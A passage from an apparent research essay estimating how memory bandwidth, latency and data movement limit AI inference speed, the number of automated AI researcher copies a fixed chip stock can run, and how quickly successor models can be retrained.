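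Better software has also made ordinary GPUs faster. The developers of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, report 230 tokens per second per user for DeepSeek V3.2, more than four times what most providers achieve with the same model. In October 2026 OpenAI released an "Ultrafast" mode of GPT-6 Astra that runs on Blackwell GPUs, the generation before Rubin, at up to eight times the model's standard speed. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) quotes an OpenAI executive who says the company used internal models to optimise the software behind this mode.

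This is a small example of the loop. AI systems improved the software that runs AI systems, and copies ran faster on the same type of chip. But an operator can also speed up each copy by using smaller batches and more GPUs per copy, so software may account for only part of the eightfold gain.

The highest speeds come from chips that keep the weights in SRAM. NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX, a descendant of the Groq chips that Erdil studied, spreads 128 GB of SRAM over 256 chips. In a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, it ran Google's Gemma 4 31B at 3,431 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of context and at 3,382 with 10,000. NVIDIA credits much of this speed to the way the chips communicate. Before the program starts, a compiler schedules every transfer down to the clock cycle, so the chips don't have to coordinate access to links while it runs. They also send results in 320-byte pieces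 as soon as each piece is ready, while the rest of the multiplication continues. Both techniques reduce latency, and in Erdil's formula lower latency raises speed more than extra bandwidth does.

But Gemma 4 31B is a small model, with 31 billion weights. SRAM takes up far more space per byte than DRAM, so holding a large model in SRAM takes many chips. Cerebras makes each of its chips from a whole silicon wafer about the size of a dinner plate. According to *Cerebras上市市值600亿美元，晶圆级芯片对赌蒸馏速度* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, about half of each wafer is SRAM, yet the wafer holds only 44 GB, compared with 288 GB of HBM on a Rubin. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would fill 23 wafers. The SRAM can deliver 21,000 TB/s, about 1,100 times as much as Rubin's HBM, but the links out of the wafer carry only 0.15 TB/s. Huxiu also reports that SRAM cells stopped shrinking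 between the last two generations of chipmaking, so newer wafers will not hold much more.

Large models can still run on such wafers. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, explains that Cerebras places successive layers on successive wafers, so the weights stay in place and only the small intermediate results cross the slow links. In August 2026, Cerebras ran GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable model, at up to 750 tokens per second. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes this as up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reported that this smaller OpenAI model had already passed 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware in February.

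| Model | Weights | Hardware | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | Groq 3 LPX (SRAM) | 3,431 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | undisclosed, smaller model | Cerebras (SRAM) | over 1,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | undisclosed, leading model | Cerebras (SRAM) | up to 750 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion, about 5 percent active | GPUs (HBM) | 230 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | undisclosed, leading model | not stated | about 54 |

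A thousandfold advantage in memory bandwidth has therefore made a leading model run 14 times as fast as a standard service not designed for speed. Er compared it with another company's fast service, for Claude Opus 4.8, and found it five times as fast.

The fastest models are still not the most capable. Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5 top the speed ranking in Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*. Mercury 2.5 is a diffusion model that writes many tokens at once. The most capable models on the same site are Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5.

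The largest models could thus become perhaps three to fifty times as fast before they reach Sankaralingam's ceilings, depending on whether they start from 750 or 54 tokens per second. A company with a fixed stock of chips could get only part of that speedup. It could reserve its few SRAM chips for the copies whose work everyone else is waiting for, and improve the software on its other chips. After that, copies would get faster mainly as better algorithms made the models smaller. By the square-root rule, a model a hundredth of the size that could do the same work would think about ten times as fast.

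### Faster thinking in a slower project

How much thinking speed matters depends on how much of a research project's time is spent thinking. Suppose half the time goes to reasoning and writing code, and the other half to waiting for experiments. By Amdahl's law, copies that think ten times as fast would complete the project 1.8 times as fast. Copies that think fifty times as fast would complete it 1.96 times as fast, and even instant thinking would only double the project's speed.

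For such a project, the memory wall's limit on a copy's speed hardly matters. Going from 60 to 3,000 tokens per second provides nearly all the available benefit, and removing every limit in the LIMINAL study would add another 2 percent. The limit matters more in work that needs few experiments. If waiting took up a twentieth of the time, copies that think fifty times as fast would make the project 14 times as fast, and instant thinking would make it 20 times as fast.

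Cerebras's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show the same effect on office work. Er reports that on GDP-Val, a set of tasks such as legal briefs and financial models, the Ultrafast mode wrote tokens up to 14 times as fast as the standard mode but finished the tasks only 5.6 times as fast. If it reached the full 14 times, the standard mode spent about 88 percent of its time writing tokens and the other 12 percent on other steps, such as running tools. Even if tokens were written instantly, the tasks would then finish at most about nine times as fast. Machine learning research probably involves a larger share of waiting, since a single experiment can run for hours or days.

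But faster decoding also shortens some of the waiting. Many AI experiments consist largely of running a model, for example to see whether a change helps it answer thousands of test questions, and these finish sooner when the model decodes faster. OpenAI's researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and check the results the next morning, and the company expects its Ultrafast mode to let them run several rounds in a working day. Faster decoding also speeds up reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model writes out many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. It does not shorten an experiment that spends a week training a new model on existing text.

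## How many copies a fixed stock of chips can run

Chips run many copies of a model far more efficiently than they run one. A model with 1.6 trillion one-byte weights fills the memory of 20 H100s. Each chip reads its memory at about 3 TB/s, so reading all the weights for one token takes 27 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.05 to 0.08 milliseconds, depending on how one counts the H100's peak speed. Serving one user therefore uses 0.2–0.3 percent of the chips' arithmetic capacity. If 100 users share each read, the read takes no longer and utilisation rises to 20–30 percent, before losses to software overhead and communication between the chips.

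A public chatbot needs many users to fill its batches. If each person uses it for ten minutes a day, the chatbot needs about 144,000 users to have 1,000 online at any moment, and more if they all sleep during the same hours. Automated researchers can work around the clock, so a company needs only 1,000 of them to keep a batch of 1,000 full. Thousands of identical AI researchers are close to ideal for batching, so the time it takes to read the weights hardly limits how many a company can run.

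The benefit of batching depends on the copies sharing their weights. If each copy learned on the job by changing all of its own weights, the chips would have to store and read a separate set for every copy, and most of that benefit would disappear.

### What each copy adds

Batching doesn't reduce the KV caches' total demand on memory, since each copy has its own cache. Artificial Analysis reports that coding agents routinely carry more than 100,000 tokens of context. Newer models support contexts this long. Li and colleagues give maximum lengths of 128,000 tokens for Qwen3 and 160,000 for DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 8,000 for the older Grok-1.

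Consider a rack of 72 B200s, which are GPUs of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, lists 192 GB of memory and 8 TB/s of bandwidth for each. The copies run Llama-3-70B, whose cache takes up 32.8 GB for a context of 100,000 tokens. The operator divides the rack into nine groups of eight GPUs and gives each group a full set of weights. For one group:

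- The eight GPUs have 1,536 GB of memory, and the weights take up 140 GB of it.
- The remaining 1,396 GB holds the caches of 42 copies.
- To write one token for every copy, the GPUs read the weights and all the caches, about 1,516 GB.
- At a combined 64 TB/s, this takes 24 milliseconds, so each copy writes 42 tokens per second.

The whole rack runs 378 copies and generates about 16,000 tokens per second. With 200,000 tokens of context, each copy's cache takes up 65.5 GB, so only 21 copies fit in a group and 189 in the rack. Each copy still generates 42 tokens per second, but the rack's total output falls by half.

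The speed stays the same because the memory is full in both cases. Generating one token for every copy means reading nearly the whole memory once, which takes a B200 24 milliseconds regardless of what the memory contains. Each copy therefore generates about 42 tokens per second. The same calculation gives 42 tokens per second for an H100, 34 for an H200 and 67 for a Rubin. NVIDIA reports 60 tokens per second for popular AI agents, which is in the same range.

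If Llama-3-70B were half the size but had the same cache, each token would take half as much arithmetic on the weights, and in Forethought's toy model the same chips could run twice as many AI researchers. But the smaller weights would free only 70 GB in each group of chips, raising the number of copies that fit from 42 to 44, or by 5 percent. Even if the weights took up no memory, only 46 copies would fit. In practice a smaller model often has fewer layers and therefore a smaller cache, but then the extra copies fit mainly because the cache is smaller.

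The rack has enough arithmetic capacity for far more copies than fit in its memory. It can perform about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations per second, and the work on the weights takes 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Counting only that work, the rack could process nearly 1.3 million tokens per second, enough for about 30,000 copies at 42 tokens per second each, or 80 times the number that fit. For the copies that do fit, the work on the weights uses only a little over 1 percent of the rack's arithmetic capacity, and the attention step adds a few percent more.

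*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes the same problem in systems that serve AI agents. These systems often run out of memory capacity before they reach their memory bandwidth limit, which leaves most of their arithmetic capacity unused. The roofline rule cannot predict this because it includes memory speed but not memory size.

### Sharing and parking caches

A company could fit in more copies if they shared part of their context. AI researchers on the same project might all begin with the same code and documentation, and the chips could store the cache for that part once. If every copy in a group shared 80,000 of its 100,000 tokens, the shared part would take up 26 GB and each copy would add only 6.6 GB. The group could then hold 209 copies rather than 42. The attention program would also have to read the shared part once for the whole batch, or the extra copies would run much more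 slowly.

Copies also spend part of their time waiting for programs and experiments to finish. A copy that waits several hours doesn't need to occupy HBM, since the system can delete its cache and rebuild it later by processing the text again. Rebuilding a 100,000-token cache for Llama-3-70B would take eight B200s about 1.4 seconds at peak speed and perhaps several seconds in practice.

Short pauses are harder to exploit. A coding agent may stop every few seconds to run a command, and rebuilding its cache each time would take more computation than generating its output, so operators prefer to store the cache. According to *AgentX InferenceXv3*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, the share of an agent's input that comes from stored caches approaches 100 percent as a session goes on, if there is enough storage. The system then has to move the caches quickly between machines, which puts some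 of the load on the interconnect.

A fixed stock of chips can therefore support more copies than it can run at once. If the copies spent half their time waiting for experiments, and the system moved their caches elsewhere while they waited, the rack in the example could support about 750 copies with 100,000 tokens of context each.

### Few fast copies or many slow ones

An operator can also leave some of the memory empty. Fewer copies mean fewer caches to read, so each copy runs faster. For the same rack and 100,000 tokens of context, memory bandwidth sets these limits:

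| Copies per group | Copies in the rack | Tokens per second for each copy | Tokens per second for the rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 370 | 3,300 |
| 5 | 45 | 211 | 9,500 |
| 10 | 90 | 137 | 12,300 |
| 21 | 189 | 77 | 14,600 |
| 42 | 378 | 42 | 16,000 |

Going from 42 copies per group to 10 makes each copy more than three times as fast and reduces the rack's output by less than a quarter. The loss is this small because the contexts are long. With five or more copies in a group, the GPUs spend more time reading caches than reading weights, so sharing the weights among more copies adds little output. With contexts of only 1,000 tokens, the same change would reduce output by about three quarters and make each copy just 7 percent faster.

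The top row is too optimistic because the table leaves out latency, which takes up a growing share of the time as copies get faster. But an AI company would probably prefer a quarter as many researchers at three times the speed, with a modest loss in total output, to filling its memory with as many slow ones as possible.

Dean works out a more extreme version of this choice for a hypothetical company in 2027. The company has 1,000 large inference chips of its own design, each with 17.8 TB of memory and 720 TB/s of bandwidth, and a model with 10 trillion weights of half a byte each. If each chip holds its own set of weights and runs as many copies as fit in its memory, the company can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. If it instead spreads each set of weights over ten chips and runs only ten copies on each group of ten, it can run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each.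 Each copy is then 30 times as fast, but the total output is about a fifteenth as large.

Both ends of that range look optimistic. Dean assumes 20,000 tokens of context, 250 layers and a width of 50,000 numbers. If each key and value number takes half a byte, a conventional cache that size would need 250 GB, but 440 copies fit on a chip only if each needs 25 GB. Compression could close the gap, since Li and colleagues report that DeepSeek's design shrinks the conventional cache up to tenfold. Without compression, the company would have about 44,000 slow copies rather than 440,000.

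At the fast end, Dean assumes that communication between the ten chips causes no delay. Generating 1,350 tokens per second leaves 0.74 milliseconds for each token. With three exchanges per layer, as in the LIMINAL model, each exchange would have to finish in under a microsecond even if reading the weights took no time.

Total output is a poor guide to which arrangement would produce more research. Many slow copies are as good as a few fast ones for work that divides easily, such as testing hundreds of unrelated ideas, but not for work that has to be done in order. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining work may cap progress even with millions of virtual researchers. Dean assumes a roughly equal preference for speed and number of copies through 2027, then a shift towards speed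 as additional copies become less useful.

### What mixtures of experts change

DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts, has almost ten times as many weights as Llama-3-70B but uses few of them for each token. At one byte per weight, the full set takes up 671 GB. If every group of eight B200s stored its own set, the weights would fill 44 percent of the memory. The operator can instead spread a single set across the whole rack, which uses about 5 percent of the rack's memory.

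With caches the size of those in the example, the rack would then hold about 400 copies of DeepSeek-V3, slightly more than it holds of Llama-3-70B. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache, so the rack could hold several times as many. If the operator filled the memory, each copy would again write about 42 tokens per second. With caches of equal size, the company can therefore run about as many copies of a much larger model at the same speed, because the extra weights take up little of the memory that the caches need.

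The arithmetic savings increase the number of copies much less, because a rack full of long contexts already has spare arithmetic capacity. A mixture-of-experts model also needs a much larger batch than a dense model to use that capacity, since each expert processes only a fraction of the tokens. In 2023 OpenAI reportedly ran GPT-4 in batches of more than 4,000, which gave each expert only about 500 tokens.

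A model that uses a twentieth of its experts for each token would need a batch of about 6,000 copies to keep a B200's arithmetic units busy, compared with about 300 for a model that uses all its weights. At 32.8 GB each, the caches for 6,000 copies would take up 197 TB, which is all the memory in 14 racks. Operators try to get closer to such batches by leaving as much memory as possible for caches. Li and colleagues describe how large installations of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, minimise the memory used for weights on each GPU and reserve most of the rest for caches.

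Mixture-of-experts models therefore widen the gap between the number of copies the chips have enough arithmetic to run and the number that fit in memory. If a new design halved the active weights again and changed nothing else, the first number would double, but a rack whose memory was already full would run the same number of copies as before.

### How large an AI workforce could be

Many estimates of a future AI workforce, like Forethought's, start from the computing power used for training. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate of about 300,000 copies of GPT-4. It also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expected that by about 2027 the resources used to train a model could run millions of instances of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. Neither quotation includes a calculation of how much memory each copy would need.

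Estimates of GPT-4's speed depend heavily on the method. GPT-4 uses 280 billion weights per token, according to outside estimates. Dividing an A100's peak arithmetic speed by the operations needed per token gives about 560 tokens per second. Dividing its memory bandwidth by the size of those weights gives about 4, which would be correct if the chips served only one user at a time. An estimate of GPT-4's serving costs in 2023 implies about 60 tokens per second per chip, which is about a tenth of the arithmetic figure and 15 times the single-user figure.

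Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* accounts for memory only indirectly, by assuming that chips achieve 5 to 30 percent of their peak arithmetic speed. The October 2025 estimate puts OpenAI's stock of chips for running models at the equivalent of 480,000 H100s. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, that comes to between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate calculation from the number of ChatGPT messages gives about 20 trillion, and Epoch AI settles on 19 trillion.

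The number of workers then depends on how many tokens equal a day of human work. A person thinking at 380 words per minute for eight hours would produce about 240,000 tokens, which makes OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. On software tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's median estimate is 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

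Counting copies by memory gives a lower estimate for AI researchers with long contexts. Eight H100s can hold the weights of Llama-3-70B and 15 caches of 100,000 tokens each. If OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents were all H100s, they could run 900,000 copies at 42 tokens per second each and write 3.3 trillion tokens a day. Newer chips would hardly change this, because a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s in arithmetic and has 2.4 times the memory. This output is about a sixth of Epoch AI's 19 trillion, so the same conversion would give 1.2 million workers instead of 7 million. OpenAI's models may have smaller caches than Llama-3-70B, and most chatbot conversations are far shorter than 100,000 tokens. Epoch AI notes that long contexts would lower utilisation and that a better model would count memory bandwidth directly.

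Dean counts bandwidth directly, along with memory capacity. He forecasts that the leading AI company will run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second in early 2027, and 600,000 at 430 by the end of the year. Some of the increase comes from the average model shrinking from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion over the same period. The figures also assume that the company has thousands of the hypothetical inference chips and that caches are small, as described above.

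The most recent estimate, from *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), relies on measurements of real systems. The paper uses projected HBM shipments to estimate how many GPUs manufacturers can make from 2025 through 2027, then multiplies by the number of agents each GPU can run at once. The full report also draws on the cost of an hour of an agent's work, and Epoch AI's summary of it gives 33 to 171 million agents for leading models. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient open model, the paper uses serving benchmarks and estimates 1.9 billion. Those benchmarks already reflect memory and interconnect limits, so the limits don't have to be modeled separately, at least at the context lengths tested.

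| Estimate | How it treats memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation in *Counting AGIs* | No separate count | 300,000 copies of GPT-4 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Through an assumed utilisation of 5 to 30 percent | 7 million workers at OpenAI |
| Dean, 2025 | Counts capacity and bandwidth | 300,000 to 600,000 copies at the leading company in 2027 |
| Li and Bye, 2026 | HBM supply and serving data | 33 to 171 million agents on chips shipped worldwide from 2025 through 2027 |

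The last two rows differ less than they appear to. Dean expects the largest companies to have 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2027, and the leading one to use 6 percent of its share to run AI researchers. Taking 15 percent of 33 to 171 million agents, and then 6 percent of that, gives between 300,000 and 1.5 million. But the copies in Dean's forecast are several times as fast as most of today's agents, so the forecast still implies more total output than the lower part of that range.

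Context length can change the estimated number of copies more than the choice of method does. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* models both prefill and decode and checks the results against real inference tests. It finds that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could have served between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second from a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on the length of the requests. At 60 tokens per second per copy, that would run 8 million to 330 million copies.

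Counting only arithmetic can also understate growth. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Epoch AI's Jason Li reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Li measured capacity with an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). Newer hardware has evidently improved at running agents by more than its arithmetic speed would suggest. A software intelligence explosion would not have these gains from newer hardware.

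Even by a cautious count, existing chips could run a very large staff of AI researchers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. With 6 percent of them, it could have run about 190,000 copies of an AI researcher with caches as large as Llama-3-70B's, each holding 100,000 tokens of context and writing 42 tokens per second continuously. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the leading AI companies had around 10,000 staff combined, not all of them researchers. Dean keeps the share at 6 percent because a larger one would give the company more AI researchers than its computing power for experiments could keep busy.

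## Whether data movement limits the training of successors

Running more copies of a model does not improve the model. To benefit from new training algorithms, an AI company usually has to train a successor from scratch, which took about three months for a leading model in 2025. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much this would slow the loop. Forethought's best guess is that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, training runs also have to become half as long, which a developer can achieve by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computation. The pace then doubles after every six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer.

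The delay is longer if automation arrives suddenly. In a simple model that starts with 100-day training runs and software progress ten times as fast as in 2025, the explosion takes about 16 months with retraining and 5 without. Both estimates assume that developers can parallelise training enough to shorten it, and Forethought notes that retraining could otherwise slow the explosion much more. As the computation shrinks, splitting it across the same chips leaves each one with less arithmetic to do for every byte it exchanges.

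### Four ways to divide a training run

Training repeats one step, often millions of times. In each step, the model makes predictions in a forward pass over a batch of text. A backward pass through the same layers then computes the gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust each weight to improve the predictions. The next step can't begin until the training program has updated the weights. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes four ways to divide this work among chips.

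In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes part of the batch. Before every update, the groups add up their gradients in an all-reduce, the same kind of exchange that slows decode. Each group receives about two numbers per weight per step, however many groups there are.

Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix across chips, as in fast decode, so the chips have to combine their results after every one or two multiplications. No other method requires such frequent communication, so developers use tensor parallelism only over their fastest links.

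Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a different set of layers. A chip sends its results only to the chip with the next layers, so there is little traffic, but the later chips have nothing to do until the first results arrive. Developers therefore cut the batch into microbatches and feed them in one after another. With p stages and m microbatches, the simplest schedule leaves each chip idle for this share of the time:

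idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + m)

The chips in an eight-stage pipeline are idle 88 percent of the time with one microbatch and 18 percent with 32. Newer schedules can remove this idle time by postponing calculations that no other chip is waiting for.

Expert parallelism works only for mixture-of-experts models. It puts different experts on different chips, so in every layer each token's intermediate results have to travel to the chips that hold its experts.

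Large training runs combine these methods because doing so multiplies the number of chips they can use, while the traffic from each method comes closer to adding than multiplying. Falcon-180B, an open model from 2023, was trained on 4,096 GPUs as 64 parallel copies, each split into 8 pipeline stages of 8 GPUs.

### Where utilisation starts to fall

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, simulated all four methods to find the largest training run that a developer could finish in three months. They used the Chinchilla rule, under which a model makes the best use of training compute when it trains on about 20 tokens per weight. A model with ten times as many weights then needs ten times as many tokens and a hundred times as much arithmetic, so it needs about a hundred times as many GPUs to finish in the same three months. But if the batch stays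 the same size, each step has only ten times as much arithmetic, so each GPU does a tenth as much per step.

Small matrix multiplications have low arithmetic intensity. When an H100 multiplies 8-bit matrices, they must be about 900 numbers on a side to keep its arithmetic units busy. With smaller matrices, those units sit idle until data arrives from memory, and the GPU also has less arithmetic to do while data arrives from other GPUs.

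Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the efficient limit where utilisation falls below 80 percent of what a single GPU can sustain:

| GPU | Ordinary models (FLOP) | Mixtures of experts (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |

The H100 has a lower limit than the older A100 because its arithmetic speed grew more than its bandwidth. The widening gap between arithmetic speed and bandwidth therefore affects training as well as decode, though only in very large runs. A three-month run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 6.5 million H100s at 40 percent utilisation. The largest training run known when the study appeared used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

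These are estimates for the hardware of 2024, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider their simpler formulas accurate only to within a factor of ten or a hundred. They also assume that GPUs never fail. A tenfold cut in all latencies would raise the H100's limit to 10²⁹ FLOP, and connecting every GPU at the speed of the links inside a machine would raise it to 4 × 10²⁹. Doing both would raise it to 5 × 10³¹.

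Beyond the efficient limit, adding GPUs still shortens the run until latency replaces bandwidth as the constraint. Up to that point, utilisation falls roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs, so doubling the number of GPUs gets about 1.6 or 1.7 times as much work done in the same time.

### The latency wall

A training run can't finish faster than its steps can run one after another, however many chips a developer has. A model with N weights trains on 20N tokens, so if each batch contains B tokens, the run takes 20N ÷ B steps.

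Epoch AI counts two multiplications per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Each takes at least a certain time because of delays within the GPU and between GPUs, so a step takes at least 4 × layers × latency. The whole run takes at least that long multiplied by the number of steps:

time ≥ (20N ÷ B) × 4 × layers × latency

Solving for N gives the largest model that can finish in a given time:

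N ≤ time × B ÷ (80 × layers × latency)

Epoch AI assumes a three-month training run, batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds. About half of that latency is the shortest time an A100 took to complete a matrix multiplication in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's tests, and the rest allows for communication. Under these assumptions, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion weights. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so training a model with N weights on 20N tokens takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations, or about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP for the largest model.

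This is the latency wall, which, unlike the efficient limit, cannot be moved by buying more chips. In a separate study of how far AI could scale by 2030, Epoch AI concluded that shortages of electric power and chips would stop the growth of training runs well before latency did.

### Short runs instead of large ones

In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips is fixed, so training runs can't keep getting larger, but they have to get shorter for the loop to keep accelerating. The latency wall grows with the square of the available time, so shortening a run from three months to three days lowers the wall by a factor of 900, to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

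A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses more compute than Anthropic used for most of the models it released in 2026. Under the Chinchilla rule, it would train a model with about 900 billion weights on 18 trillion tokens. With Epoch AI's figures for batch size, layers and latency, the run has about 4.6 million steps of at least 4.3 milliseconds each, so it takes at least five and a half hours. But 100,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilisation would need 29 days. Finishing in five and a half hours would take nearly 13 million H100s at that utilisation.

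Training runs reach the efficient limit sooner. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, this limit also grows with the square of the training time, so a limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a three-month run becomes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a three-day run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would start to lose utilisation if a developer tried to finish it in less than about six days, and finishing it in six days would require some 460,000 H100s. With the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, the run would take about two and a half days, compared with 1.7 days if no utilisation were lost.

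Better algorithms change the balance. Suppose a developer uses them to train equally capable models with less computation:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Time for the arithmetic on 100,000 H100s | Shortest run at good utilisation | Latency floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 29 days | 6.4 days | 5.5 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 2.9 days | 2 days | 1.7 hours |
| 10²⁴ | 7 hours | 15 hours | 33 minutes |

As a training run's computation shrinks, its arithmetic time falls in proportion, but the minimum time set by data movement falls only with the square root of the computation. On 100,000 H100s, the two are equal when a run takes about 1.4 days. For shorter runs, data movement cancels a growing share of each further gain, though a small one at first. The smallest run in the table would take about 9 hours on these chips, instead of 7 hours for the arithmetic alone.

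Training would have to become about 20 times as fast before data movement mattered. In Forethought's median case, the developer uses only one in six doublings of software efficiency to shorten training, so efficiency would have to improve by a factor of tens of millions. In an aggressive case, where the developer uses every second doubling this way, a factor of about 400 would be enough. For pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, the total amount of arithmetic is therefore likely to matter more than data movement for most of a software intelligence explosion.

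The table assumes 20 tokens per weight and the same batch size and number of layers for all three runs. Smaller models usually have fewer layers, which shortens each step, but they also train best with smaller batches, which means more steps. Many developers train on far more than 20 tokens per weight to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. With ten times as many, a 10²⁶ run has about three times as many steps if the batch size stays the same.

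The latency could be higher too. Epoch AI's study of scaling to 2030 estimated 400 microseconds per layer and step for a cluster of 300 million H100s, compared with 36 in the calculation above. At that latency, a 10²⁶ run would take at least two and a half days. But such a run would need a far smaller cluster, so the estimate is probably too high here.

### Larger batches and shallower models

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph name two changes to training that could move both limits. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, and models with fewer layers make each step shorter. Quadrupling the batch size would cut the latency floor and the shortest efficient run to a quarter.

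The obstacle is the critical batch size. The gradient from a small batch is noisy because a few texts don't represent the whole dataset. Doubling a small batch makes the gradient more accurate and nearly halves the number of steps. Once the gradient is accurate enough, more text adds little. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the trade-off with two minimums, the fewest tokens that can bring a model to a given quality and the fewest steps. For a batch of size B and a critical size C:

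tokens = fewest tokens × (1 + B ÷ C)

steps = fewest steps × (1 + C ÷ B)

At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of steps. With a batch a quarter of that size, it needs only 25 percent more tokens than the minimum but five times as many steps. Quadrupling the critical size reverses these figures, so the run needs five times the minimum number of tokens. Processing the extra tokens takes more arithmetic, so very large batches speed up a run only if the developer has spare chips.

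The limits depend heavily on how fast the critical batch size grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that it grows with the sixth root of training compute. Bergsma and colleagues trained hundreds of small models and found that it grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens, regardless of model size. An earlier independent study by Zhang and colleagues found almost the same exponent. Epoch AI calculates that this faster growth would raise the efficient limit for a three-month run from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

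For a run on 18 trillion tokens, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a critical batch of 30 to 40 million tokens, which would bring the latency floor for 10²⁶ FLOP below an hour. But they fitted the formula to a model with 302 million weights, about 3,000 times smaller than the one in this example.

Measurements during training are less favourable. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) continued training saved versions of two open models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, at several batch sizes to find the largest batch that did no harm. This critical size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens. They then trained the smaller model again, doubling the batch whenever the critical size had grown enough. This took 43 percent fewer steps and produced a slightly better model. They say it is unclear whether the pattern within a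 run is consistent with the square-root law across runs.

Developers already use batches larger than 4 million tokens. *LIBRA* (2026) reports that the batch size grew from 4 to 16 million tokens during the training of Llama 3, and from 16 to 128 million during that of the Chinese model MiniMax-01. However, large batches may be best only near the end of training. *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (2026) finds that on hard tasks the most data-efficient schedule keeps the batch small for most of the run. After a late switch to large batches, the model quickly catches up with one that used them throughout. A developer who wants to save tokens would therefore take more steps, which makes it harder to shorten the run.

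Another option is a better optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Most optimisers use only the slope of the error, but second-order methods also use its curvature, which allows larger and better-aimed steps. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025), a second-order method called full Gauss-Newton reached a target in 54 steps with batches of 240 million tokens. Muon, a recent optimiser, needed 16 times as many steps with batches of 40 million tokens, and larger batches barely helped. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that second-order methods will be practical for the largest models, because computing the full curvature is normally intractable.

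The evidence is mixed on whether Muon keeps its advantage over AdamW, the standard optimiser, at very large batch sizes. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) finds that it does. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) finds that the advantage shrank at the largest batches in tests on a model with 320 million weights.

There is less research on shallower models. Epoch AI found no studies testing whether the usual fourth-root growth in the number of layers is the best choice. In some experiments, removing up to half of the middle layers from trained models reduced quality only slightly. If developers could train good models with half the layers from the start, the latency floor would halve and decode would have fewer sequential operations.

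Bergsma and colleagues found that using a smaller model and more text can also shorten training. With large batches, their models with 266 million weights and 80 tokens per weight took less time and less total computation to train than models with 610 million weights and 20 tokens per weight.

### Training with less communication

Developers can also have groups of chips exchange data less often. In ordinary data parallelism, the groups exchange gradients at every step. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps on different text. The groups then average the changes they made to the weights, use the average to update a shared model, and start again from that model. If they do this every 100 steps, they exchange data a hundredth as often.

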